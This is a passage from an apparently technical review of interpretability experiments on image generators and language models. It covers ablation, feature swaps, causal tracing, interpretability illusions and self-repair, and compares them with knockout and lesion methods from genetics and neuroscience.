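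These figures should be compared with a baseline, because the method first has to reconstruct the picture inside the model, and this alone alters it. Reconstruction without any edit gave ratios of 0.68 for "smiling" and 0.21 for "big nose". The "big nose" feature therefore has a specific but weak effect.

The ratio has two weaknesses as a measure of specificity. Because it ignores direction, an edit that removed smiles could score as well as one that added them. It also counts every other labelled attribute as a side effect, including any that naturally changes with the target. A smile moves the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so a feature that only produced natural smiles would still score lower. Geneticists would call this vertical pleiotropy and would not count it against the gene.

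Finally, the **measure that scores a removal should be independent** of the method that chose the feature. In *GAN Dissection*, the same measure guided the search for tree units and scored their removal. If the segmentation network labelled some texture as trees, the search could pick units for that texture, and removing them would be scored as removing trees. Conceptor uses CLIP to compare pictures, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to read the prompt, so both may miss the same distinctions. Nguyen and colleagues kept ResNet50 out of the search for positive components. For the negative ones, they used only photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly, which may have favoured features that this classifier relies on.

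The choice of classifier can affect the result, even when the classifier is independent. He and colleagues trained four classifiers of different designs on the same photographs of faces. All four were accurate, but the editing precision ratio varied substantially depending on which one they used.

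## Swapping features between images, prompts and denoising steps

A swap is a more demanding test than a removal. The content of a feature from one picture, the donor, has to appear in another, the recipient, while the rest of the recipient stays the same. Damaging whatever draws hats can remove a hat from a picture, but it is unlikely to turn a fedora into a bowler. A failed swap proves less than a successful one, since the feature's level may be nearly the same in both pictures.

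When geneticists swapped parts of two *Hox* genes, they found that each protein could perform the other's function. In an image generator, the informative result of a swap is usually a change in the image. If the donor's hat feature encodes the hat's shape, the recipient's hat should take on that shape.

### Exchanging concept tokens

The cleanest swaps come from networks designed for swapping. The network in *Visual Concepts Tokenization* (VCT) represents each picture with 20 concept tokens. Each token collects information from the picture through cross-attention, and the tokens never exchange information with one another. To swap colours, the experimenter replaces the object-colour token from a picture of a green ball with the one from a picture of a red cube, then checks whether the rebuilt picture shows a red ball.

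EncDiff, the system in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, reduces a picture to 20 numbers. A small separate network expands each number into a token for the diffusion model.

To confirm that a swap changed only one thing, the experimenter has to know everything that could have changed. No one can list all of that for a photograph, so both teams relied mainly on artificial datasets. Every picture in Shapes3D, for example, shows one object in a room, and six factors determine it completely: the colours of the wall, the floor and the object, and the object's shape, size and orientation.

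Both teams report two scores, each with a maximum of 1. For the FactorVAE score, the tester holds one factor constant while the others vary, finds the token that changes least, and checks how reliably that token identifies the constant factor. The DCI score is high when each token helps predict only one factor.

| Dataset | Known factors | VCT: FactorVAE | VCT: DCI | EncDiff: FactorVAE | EncDiff: DCI |
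|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 6 | 0.957 | 0.884 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 0.689 | 0.475 | 0.872 | 0.685 |
| Cars3D | 3 | 0.966 | 0.382 | 0.773 | 0.279 |

EncDiff separates the factors of Shapes3D almost perfectly. Its low scores on Cars3D may be partly due to the labels, which leave out properties such as colour. A token that encoded only the car's colour would not raise the score.

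Both scores, however, measure how the tokens respond to pictures, not what swapping them does. A token could respond to one factor and still alter several when swapped. The two teams show examples of swaps, but on Shapes3D they could easily go further by swapping one token in thousands of pictures and having a classifier check all six factors in each result.

VCT is also trained on something close to its own test. During training, the program replaces one token with a token from another picture, draws the result, converts it back into tokens and penalises the network if any other token has changed. Clean swaps are therefore partly a result of this training. But the separation does not depend entirely on the penalty, since the DCI score on Shapes3D was still 0.731 without it. The score fell to 0.008 when the researchers let the tokens exchange information.

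EncDiff has no such penalty. Like any diffusion model, it learns only to predict noise, so its clean swaps are better evidence that separate parts can arise without explicit training for them. The separation still depends heavily on the design. The DCI score fell from 0.969 to 0.637 when the researchers fed in the tokens by a method other than cross-attention, and to 0.178 when they replaced the diffusion model with an ordinary decoder.

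VCT's most impressive swaps are of whole objects. On pictures of several simple solids, a single token came to represent a single object, and the researchers could move an object into another scene by moving its token. They could even produce scenes with more objects than any picture in the dataset, so the token's content worked in a setting the network had not been trained on. It is unclear whether this would work for a street or a crowd. EncDiff's developers acknowledge that complex data remains a challenge, and most of these pictures are only 64 pixels wide.

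### Swapping SAE features in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo has no slots for colour or shape, so Surkov and colleagues used the features their SAEs had found in four of its blocks. They tested these features on RIEBench, a benchmark in which the two prompts in each pair differ in one respect, as with the pig and the bunny.

In that swap the pig is the donor and the bunny the recipient. To choose the features, the researchers first have a segmentation model outline each animal. For every feature, they average the coefficient inside each outline, which gives $s_i^{\text{donor}}$ and $s_i^{\text{recip}}$, and then compute

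$$\gamma_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{donor}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{donor}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{recip}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{recip}}}$$

A feature that supplies 5% of the activity in the pig and 1% in the bunny scores 0.04. During the swap, the program adds the vectors of the highest-scoring features and, for most types of edit, subtracts those of the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers repeat this with different numbers of features and at different strengths.

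RIEBench covers nine types of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs of prompts for each and 296 in all. Surkov and colleagues started with 50 pairs per type and kept those in which both pictures showed what they should and the outlines fitted. They scored each swap by the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the donor's prompt, which indicates how much content was transferred, and by LPIPS, which measures how different the new picture looks from the recipient. A good swap raises CLIP similarity without raising LPIPS much.

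They compared swapping SAE features with two alternatives. The first was swapping individual neurons. Each block has 51,200 neurons and 5,120 SAE features. The second was steering, which moves all of a block's activity inside the outlines at once. For eight of the nine types of edit, the SAE features transferred more of the donor's content for a given amount of disturbance.

The exception was deleting an object. The program subtracted the object's features and added those of the background, but the object often moved to another part of the picture. The prompt still named the object, and seven of the eleven cross-attention blocks were untouched, so the generator could still draw it elsewhere. Someone who measured only the original location would count this as a successful removal.

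Steering also did well, and the more SAE features the researchers moved at normal strength, the closer the results came to steering. The content is evidently in the blocks' activity, whichever method is used to move it. The SAE adds the ability to move part of that content and leave the rest.

Surkov and colleagues also studied what each block contributes by ablating whole blocks and counting how many of the features chosen for each type of edit came from each block.

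| Block | Effect of ablating the whole block | Edits that drew most on its features |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Changes the composition, including the size and framing of objects | None |
| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | None |
| up.0.0 | Removes local detail and leaves the composition mostly intact | Changing, adding or deleting objects; content; pose |
| up.0.1 | Removes most colour and texture | Colour, material, background, style |

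The two methods agree about up.0.1 but seem to disagree about down.2.1. Ablating down.2.1 has a large effect, yet it supplied few features for the swaps, probably because of how the pictures were paired. Both pictures in a pair come from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions are alike. Their composition features therefore have similar levels and score close to zero, even if the picture depends heavily on them. The counts also show which features are more active in the donor, not how much those features affect the picture.

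Turning features up or down showed how local their effects are. The researchers measured change by adding up the differences in red, green and blue at each pixel, for a maximum of 765. When they turned features in up.0.1 down strongly, the picture changed by an average of 125.0 where the feature had been active and 26.8 elsewhere. For down.2.1, the figures were 148.2 and 116.0. (The heading in the published table reverses the two regions, contradicting the text.) The composition features in down.2.1 therefore change much of the picture outside the area where they are active. This isn't necessarily a fault, because moving one large object changes everything around it.

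For down.2.1, the team also ran a strict gain-of function test. They gave the generator an empty prompt, switched off all the block's features but one, and compared the resulting picture with a short description of that feature. A vision-language model had written the description from pictures that activate the feature. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for pictures that strongly activate the feature and 0.12 for random pictures. So on average, these features produce roughly the same content that activates them.

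### How a working feature can appear to do nothing

Surkov and colleagues found that the same features worked without retraining in SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo derives. But adding a feature for tiger texture in the obvious way had no visible effect there, even at twice the strength that worked otherwise.

The cause is classifier-free guidance, a technique many diffusion models use to follow prompts more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

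$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_c + \alpha\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Suppose adding the feature shifts a prediction by $d$. If the experimenter adds it in both passes, the difference between the two predictions stays the same and $\hat\epsilon$ moves by only $d$. If the experimenter adds it only in the pass with the prompt, $\hat\epsilon$ moves by $(1+\alpha)\,d$, which is eight times as far when $\alpha = 7$. Surkov and colleagues got the best results by adding the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtracting it in the other, which moves $\hat\epsilon$ by $(1+2\alpha)\,d$. An experimenter who overlooked guidance could easily conclude that the tiger feature has no causal role.

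### Restoring one state in a damaged run

A swap can also take place between two runs of the same prompt, one of them damaged. This is causal tracing, which Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted from work on language models. It has three steps:

1. Run Stable Diffusion normally on a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and record the activations.
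2. Run it again after adding random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh". The style disappears.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but copy one layer's activations from the normal run at every denoising step. If the style returns, that layer carries enough information to restore it.

This resembles rescuing a knocked-out gene, except that the experimenter restores something downstream of the damage and leaves the damaged word as it is. A positive result shows that the layer is sufficient to bring the style back in an otherwise damaged run, but not that it is necessary.

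Basu and colleagues restored the 70 layers of the U-net one at a time, using hundreds of captions for each of four attributes: objects, style, colour and action. Many layers could restore an attribute, and the set of layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored only style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle block restored only action.

In the text encoder, by contrast, a single state restored all four. That state was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject, such as "Gogh". The team then made the model forget styles and objects by editing that layer's weights. The same edit failed in each of the other eleven self-attention layers.

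Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the same single state in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd. They suspect that the state arises only when a model uses one CLIP text encoder by itself. They also found no strong effects when they traced DeepFloyd's U-net.

They therefore tried a different swap, giving most cross-attention layers the full prompt, with the artist's name, and a few neighbouring layers a prompt that asked only for a painting. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two layers was enough to remove the artist's style. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, removing a style took three layers and removing an object took five.

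This result is compatible with the earlier tracing, in which cross-attention layers hardly mattered for style, because layers can be necessary for a style without being able to produce it alone. Tracing tests whether one layer can restore the style when the rest of the network has received a damaged prompt, while the prompt swap tests whether the style survives when a few layers do not receive the artist's name.

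DeepFloyd again behaved differently. One set of layers controlled who appeared as the British monarch and another controlled who appeared as the president of the United States, so a map made with one prompt would have been wrong for the other.

### Does finding a state show where to edit?

Many researchers treat a successful edit as confirmation that they have found the right place in a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on the language model GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that the model stated correctly, such as which country Paris is in, and traced each one to find the layers that could restore it. They then used an editing method called ROME at various layers to replace each fact with a false one.

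If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing has the largest effect. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Edits succeeded so often that there was little variation for tracing to predict. The average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. If an edit works at almost any layer, its success at the expected layer doesn't confirm that the layer is special. Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and datasets. When they designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing results and editing success were related, but always editing an early-to-middle layer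 still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion is a partial counterexample, because the edit worked only in the layer that tracing had picked out. But this comparison uses averages for whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. The averages can't show whether tracing and editing would agree prompt by prompt in an image generator. An experimenter should also try the edit where it ought to fail, as Basu and colleagues did in 2023.

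### When in the denoising process a swap works

An experimenter can choose when to make a swap as well as where. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) varied the timing of the swap without changing the network's internals. They began with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched partway through to "a realistic photo of an old person", and had a vision-language model judge whether the finished picture showed an old person. They repeated this for every possible switching point, with several starting noises, for about 800 descriptions in five image generators.

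Let $\tau$ be the share of the denoising process remaining, so $\tau$ is 1 at pure noise and 0 at the finished picture. The researchers write $\tau_{50}$ for the point at which a switch works half the time. A high $\tau_{50}$ means the concept has to enter early.

Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to enter the prompt earliest, followed by age and gender, while accessories could enter latest. In SDXL, switching to a prompt with an accessory still worked half the time with only 41% of denoising left. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which use a newer training method called rectified flow, generally fixed concepts earlier than the other three models.

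The timing also depended on the surroundings. A horse had to be added to a living room earlier than a cat did. Medical scrubs had to be added earlier on a street than in a hospital, and a suit had to be added earlier in a hospital than on a street. The step at which clothing is settled therefore varies with the scene, probably because something unusual for the scene needs more denoising steps to fit in.

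Carrying content over conflicts with leaving the rest of the picture alone. Görgün and colleagues tested this conflict on 88 pairs of prompts, with 20 starting noises each. They used CLIP to measure how similar the new picture was to the original, and how closely the change between the pictures followed the change between the prompts.

| Edit | Similarity to the original picture | Change in the requested direction |
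|---|---|---|
| Switch at $\tau_{30}$ (late) | 0.934 | 0.101 |
| Switch at $\tau_{50}$ | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| Switch at $\tau_{70}$ | 0.835 | 0.168 |
| Switch at $\tau_{90}$ (early) | 0.768 | 0.196 |
| NTI+P2P, an existing editing method | 0.867 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow, an existing editing method | 0.832 | 0.063 |

Switching the prompt earlier adds more of the concept but also changes more of the rest of the image. Switching at $\tau_{50}$ did better than either established method on both measures, because of its timing alone.

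Adding "old" partway through denoising is more like switching a gene on late than like a conditional knockout, which disables a gene at a chosen time. The counterpart to a conditional knockout would be to start with "an old person" and then drop "old". Görgün and colleagues also tried this, but found the results less stable and harder to interpret, so they relied on insertion.

A late failure may also mean either that the person's age was already fixed or that it could still change but too few steps remained to draw the wrinkles. A conditional knockout in an adult animal does not have quite this problem, because the experimenter can keep the animal alive for longer. With a diffusion model, one could add back some noise and run more steps, but that would also allow other parts of the picture to change.

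Experiments on internal features give a somewhat different timetable. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) trained SAEs on activations from different stages of denoising. Early on, activating an object's features in a chosen region could rearrange the picture. Halfway through, the same kind of edit distorted the picture but no longer moved the main objects. Activating book features in the upper left of one picture left the large book where it was but turned a teacup in that corner into a book. Applying features across the whole picture at this stage still changed its style, and stronger edits changed it more.

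Görgün and colleagues found that style has to enter early, yet edits to image features can still change it halfway through. Differences in the models and measures may fully explain this, but the two kinds of edit also work differently. A new prompt can only act through the connections that bring text into the picture, and Mazur and colleagues found that in FLUX the text has little influence on image features by the last step. An edit to image features bypasses those connections. The failure of a late prompt change may therefore show only that the network has stopped relying on the prompt.

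Surkov and colleagues saw a similar order in SDXL, where features from the style block took effect at later steps than features from the composition block. The later they began an intervention, the more of the original picture survived. Yet the set of active features changed little after the first few steps, so a researcher could not have worked out when a feature matters by looking at when it is active.

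### Swaps that work by an unused route

A swap may produce exactly the right change through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection about language models in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and it is the most serious objection to using swaps to find out how a network works.

Their simplest example has three hidden units. Suppose the input $x$ is the width of a hat's brim in the prompt and the output $y$ is the width in the picture:

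$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x) \qquad\qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries information from the input to the output. Although $h_1$ varies with the input, it doesn't affect the output. Changing $h_2$ would affect the output, but $h_2$ is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the recipient has $x = 3$ and the donor has $x = 5$. Swapping $h_3$ gives $y = 5$, as expected. An experimenter could instead swap along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, by measuring how far each picture lies along that direction and moving the recipient to the donor's position. The hidden units then change from $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 3 = 5$. This matches the donor's output exactly, even though $h_3$ has not changed. The pictures differ along this direction because of $h_1$, but the output changes because of $h_2$, a unit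 that is otherwise always silent.

Removing the same direction does not reveal the mistake. Setting the recipient's position along it to zero gives $(1.5, -1.5, 3)$ and an output of 0, so the direction appears both necessary and sufficient for the brim. To find the mistake, one has to test the direction's two components separately. Swapping $h_1$ alone changes nothing, and neither does swapping $h_2$ alone, because $h_2$ is 0 in both pictures.

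Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They used optimisation to search one layer for a direction that, when swapped between sentences with the names in opposite orders, would make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each swap removed, where 100% means no preference remains and anything higher means the model prefers the wrong name.

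| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The direction they found in the layer | 46.7% |
| Only the component that later layers can read | 13.5% |
| Only the component that later layers cannot read | 0% |
| The entire layer | −8% |

Swapping one direction had a large effect, while swapping the entire layer slightly helped the model. Removing the component that does not affect later layers also eliminated more than two-thirds of the direction's effect. The layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the possible directions have no effect on later layers, which makes such components easy to find by accident.

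For comparison, the team searched for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Swapping that direction removed 140.7% of the preference, and swapping the entire stream removed 123.6%, so the two effects were similar. Makelov and colleagues also showed that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit that ROME makes. This could explain what Hase and colleagues saw, because an edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer whether or not the fact is stored there.

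Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), also writing about language models, object to the definition of an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition, so the test may reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attribute the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their swaps.

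The three-unit network supports part of this reply, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. If one describes the same network with rotated axes, the suspect direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and two other directions become the unread and dormant pair. Which route counts as the one in use therefore depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the network, which is much less natural. A direction that has a larger effect than the entire layer containing it still needs an explanation, though Wu and colleagues may well be right that "illusion" is too strong a word.

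The objection applies more strongly to some swaps in image generators than to others. In VCT, the tokens are the only source of information about the picture, so a token swap cannot act through an unused route that bypasses them. Swaps of SAE features in SDXL Turbo are also fairly safe from the objection, because Surkov and colleagues chose the features for their activity, without searching for directions that had the desired effect, and added them to the output that each block passes on. The objection is more serious for the swap that gives different prompts to different cross-attention layers, because the network never received two prompts at once in training, and the experimenters searched for the layers where this had the effect they wanted.

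## Tests for redundancy and compensation inside networks

Most of what researchers know about redundancy and compensation inside networks comes from language models. These are easier to test than image generators because a single number, the margin, measures how much removing part of the network weakens the right answer. The margin is the model's score for the right word minus its score for a particular wrong one.

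The first well-known case appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild* in 2022. To complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses attention heads called name movers, which copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the copying. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect among whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, and named it the Hydra effect (described in Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026).

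Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), measured how much of a loss the rest of the network makes good:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in margin} - \text{change in direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the margin and removing it lowers the margin by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair can also be negative, because later parts of the network may work worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

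Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to neurons that normally counteract an attention head and do so less when it is removed, and partly to normalisation. Before the output, the network rescales the total of its contributions to a standard size, so removing one can make the others count for more. But self-repair varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and they doubted that it had a single explanation.

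### Finding backups by removing parts together

While a network is intact, a backup part that does nothing until another part fails looks just like a useless part. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that no score can distinguish the two if it relies only on a part's activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Component attribution cannot distinguish them either.

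Their solution is to measure each candidate $u$ twice, once with a chosen set of parts $S$ in place and once without it:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

$E$ is how much the model's predictions change when the experimenter removes $u$. A backup has large positive growth, while a part that matters equally in both conditions has zero growth. Geneticists make the same comparison when they delete a gene from yeast that already lacks another.

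This also avoids testing every group. The change in $u$'s effect equals the sum of the interactions of every size between $u$ and the members of $S$, and the experimenter can measure it with a few runs per candidate. The sum doesn't show which members of $S$ the backup replaces.

Gong and colleagues tried the method on the name circuit. Removing three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

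The researchers then used the method to rank all 141 remaining heads, without giving it the list of known backups. The method compares the intact and damaged networks. For a randomly chosen pair of one known backup and one other head, it ranks the backup higher 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact network alone and 76.7% for the best score from the damaged network alone.

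To check whether any comparable damage would make these heads more important, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the model's predictions. Removing these sets instead gave a figure of only 40%, slightly worse than guessing. This control is much stricter than removing random parts because it rules out the possibility that the backups respond to damage in general.

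The researchers also tested whether the backups keep the margin up. They removed the name movers again but held the eight known backups at the outputs they had in the intact network. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads that the method had picked lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random figure varied widely.

The evidence for other circuits and models is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to do more of the repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, the heads the method picked completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next-best heads of the same type in only five.

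### Backup or counterweight

The eight heads were already adding 0.57 to the margin before any removal, although Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair usually comes from a **counterweight**, a part that constantly opposes another part. When the experimenter removes the part it opposes, the opposition disappears too, so the counterweight seems to have started helping.

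To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a part gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then setting it to any value $v$ amounts to a **dose**:

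$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if it takes its partner's value. A part that switches on only in an emergency should stay level as the dose falls and then suddenly rise. A counterweight should respond in proportion throughout:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

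$E_r$ is what a later part $r$ contributes to the verdict, and $\gamma_r$ is negative when $r$ is a counterweight. One neuron in the intact Gemma model lowered the margin by 2.1, but as the dose moved away from normal, the neuron eventually raised the margin by 3.9.

The researchers chose 81 later parts by looking at the words their weights promote or suppress. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights, and the other 16 weakened along with the main neurons. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. Because these test doses lie between the fitted ones, the result shows that the response is smooth but does not rule out a gentle curve, and the response levelled off beyond −1.

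Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name circuit by swapping two of the name movers towards the wrong name. Of the ten heads late enough in the network to respond, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled seven heads as backup name movers. Five of those followed the law and two hardly responded.

The two teams' results are more compatible than their wording suggests. Under the toy rule $c = 0.6(1-a)$, the backup is inactive while $a$ is intact and becomes more active linearly as $a$ falls, so inactivity in the intact network does not prove that a part has a switch. Gong and colleagues also found that removing more name movers made the backups more active, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, though three removals are too few to tell a linear response from a switch.

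In the name circuit, the counterweight explanation fits most of the heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test, though they accept that other parts may be inactive until another part is removed. Ahmad and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both found that normalisation plays a small role. It explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues examined, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed.

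A small drop in the margin after an ablation correctly measures how much the part matters on balance if the part has a counterweight, since the two normally cancel. If the part has an emergency backup instead, the drop understates what the part contributes in the intact network.

### The replacement value sets the dose

Zero, mean and resample ablation all set a part to some value $v$, so each delivers a dose, usually one whose size the experimenter doesn't know.

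| Replacement | Dose | What Ahmad and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $2m/\Delta$ | Neutral only if the midpoint happens to be zero |
| Mean over a balanced set of prompts | 0 on average | As large as 5.1 on some pairs |
| Value from a random prompt of the same task | Near 1 or near −1 | Depends on which kind of prompt is drawn |

For example, a hat feature might have a level of 4.8 in a picture of a bowler and 5.0 in a picture of a fedora. Replacing the bowler's level with the fedora's is a dose of −1. Setting it to zero is a dose of 49, far outside the range these two pictures produce.

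Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons whose removal weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Zeroing all 12 lowered the right answer's margin over the other by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the 12 neurons' individual effects, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on ten new questions.

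When Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. A typical neuron had an activation of about 2.53, only 0.12 away from its average on the other questions, so zeroing it moved it about twenty times as far as changing the question did. The model needs these neurons to be active, but there is no sign that they hold anything specific to Paris or Stockholm.

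The two methods sometimes agree. Yavuz's second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons by zero ablation. In one of the three models tested, zeroing these neurons removed 1.31 times the margin, and replacing their values with those from a different question removed 1.37 times. Either method reveals the neurons' role here because their values matter.

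The *Lion King* question came from an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, which reported that removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a change requires, and this time used a swap to select 12, giving them the values they had when the model was asked only for the main character. The swap made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping random neurons never did.

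Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence was lower and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

Disturbing either subset is enough to lose the answer "Scar", so the subsets are not backups for each other. If each could sustain "Scar" on its own, the answer would survive when only one was disturbed. The model can arrive at "Simba" in several ways, but this doesn't mean it has several ways to keep "Scar".

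### Sudden silencing and living without a part

A knockout animal develops without the gene, so its cells can adjust the activity of other genes and its brain can learn to compensate. A network, by contrast, learns its task with the feature present, and its weights stay fixed when ablation removes the feature. Ablation is therefore closer to injecting a drug that temporarily silences part of an animal's brain. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading such silencing can be.

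In zebra finches, a brain region called Nif sends signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Silencing Nif reduced the song to something like the babbling of young finches. Birds whose Nif was destroyed did not start singing again until two days after the operation, but then sang much as before.

To see what happened in between, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with the most complete damage, HVC's resting activity fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. The birds began singing again after about an hour. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but the songs were back to normal by the second day. Destroying Nif was therefore also harmful at first, until HVC recovered.

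The recovery didn't depend on practice, since HVC's activity pattern returned mostly overnight, when the birds were not singing. In a computer simulation, an increase in each HVC neuron's excitability after it lost its input from Nif was enough to restore the pattern. Otchy and colleagues can't exclude other mechanisms, but they conclude that Nif is permissive for song, meaning that HVC needs Nif's input to keep working normally but Nif doesn't produce the song.

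The same contrast appeared in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex ruined their timing. One of these rats later lost the same region permanently and performed normally when tested ten days afterwards.

Not every brief disturbance has this effect. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that shining light on modified Nif fibres in HVC for a fifth of a second left the song unchanged in four birds. The light did change HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds, so the effect may depend on how long or how completely the experimenter cuts off Nif's input.

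Permanent damage can hide a part's role. In monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. The review *Methods matter* reports that destroying either one causes only temporary problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. An experimenter who destroyed only one and waited before testing would wrongly conclude that it has no role in eye movements.

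An ablated network resembles the finch in its first hours without Nif, except that its later layers cannot adjust to the loss. They may fail only because they no longer receive an input they were trained on. Ablation can therefore overstate a feature's importance when later layers break, or understate it when the network repairs itself. Mean ablation should reduce the overstatement.

### Image generators with missing layers

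There seem to be few direct tests of self-repair in image generators. However, engineers have removed whole layers to make generators smaller and faster, and some of their results are relevant to redundancy.

In *Pluggable Pruning with Contiguous Layer Distillation for Diffusion Transformers*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) removed one, two or three of the 60 layers in the generator Qwen-Image and tested how accurately it could still draw long pieces of text. Accuracy barely fell. Removing neighbouring layers did less harm than removing layers far apart.

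The result from Ma and colleagues looks more like the positive interaction between two yeast genes in the same molecular machine than like redundancy. If neighbouring layers were spare copies of each other, removing both should be especially harmful, because no copy would remain. Ma and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of redundancy, but they also describe the neighbours as tightly coupled units, which fits the yeast comparison better.

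Other generators are more fragile. *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that removing a single block often did severe damage, and that removing an early one could make generation fail completely. Compressing a block did much less harm than removing it. By contrast, *Calibri* (2026), using 64 prompts and an automatic measure of image quality, reports that skipping certain blocks in FLUX sometimes improved the pictures. The models and measures differ too much to say whether image generators in general have redundant layers.

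None of these experiments shows self-repair. A picture may stay intact after a layer is removed because other layers compensate, or because the layer contributed little in the first place. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to measure what the remaining layers do after the removal, as Gong and colleagues did.

### Another route to the same picture

The closest thing to a backup in an image generator comes from work on memorised pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) concluded that one compact set of neurons holds this ability, because searches using different samples of memorised prompts found overlapping sets, and attempts to extract the images failed once those neurons were removed.

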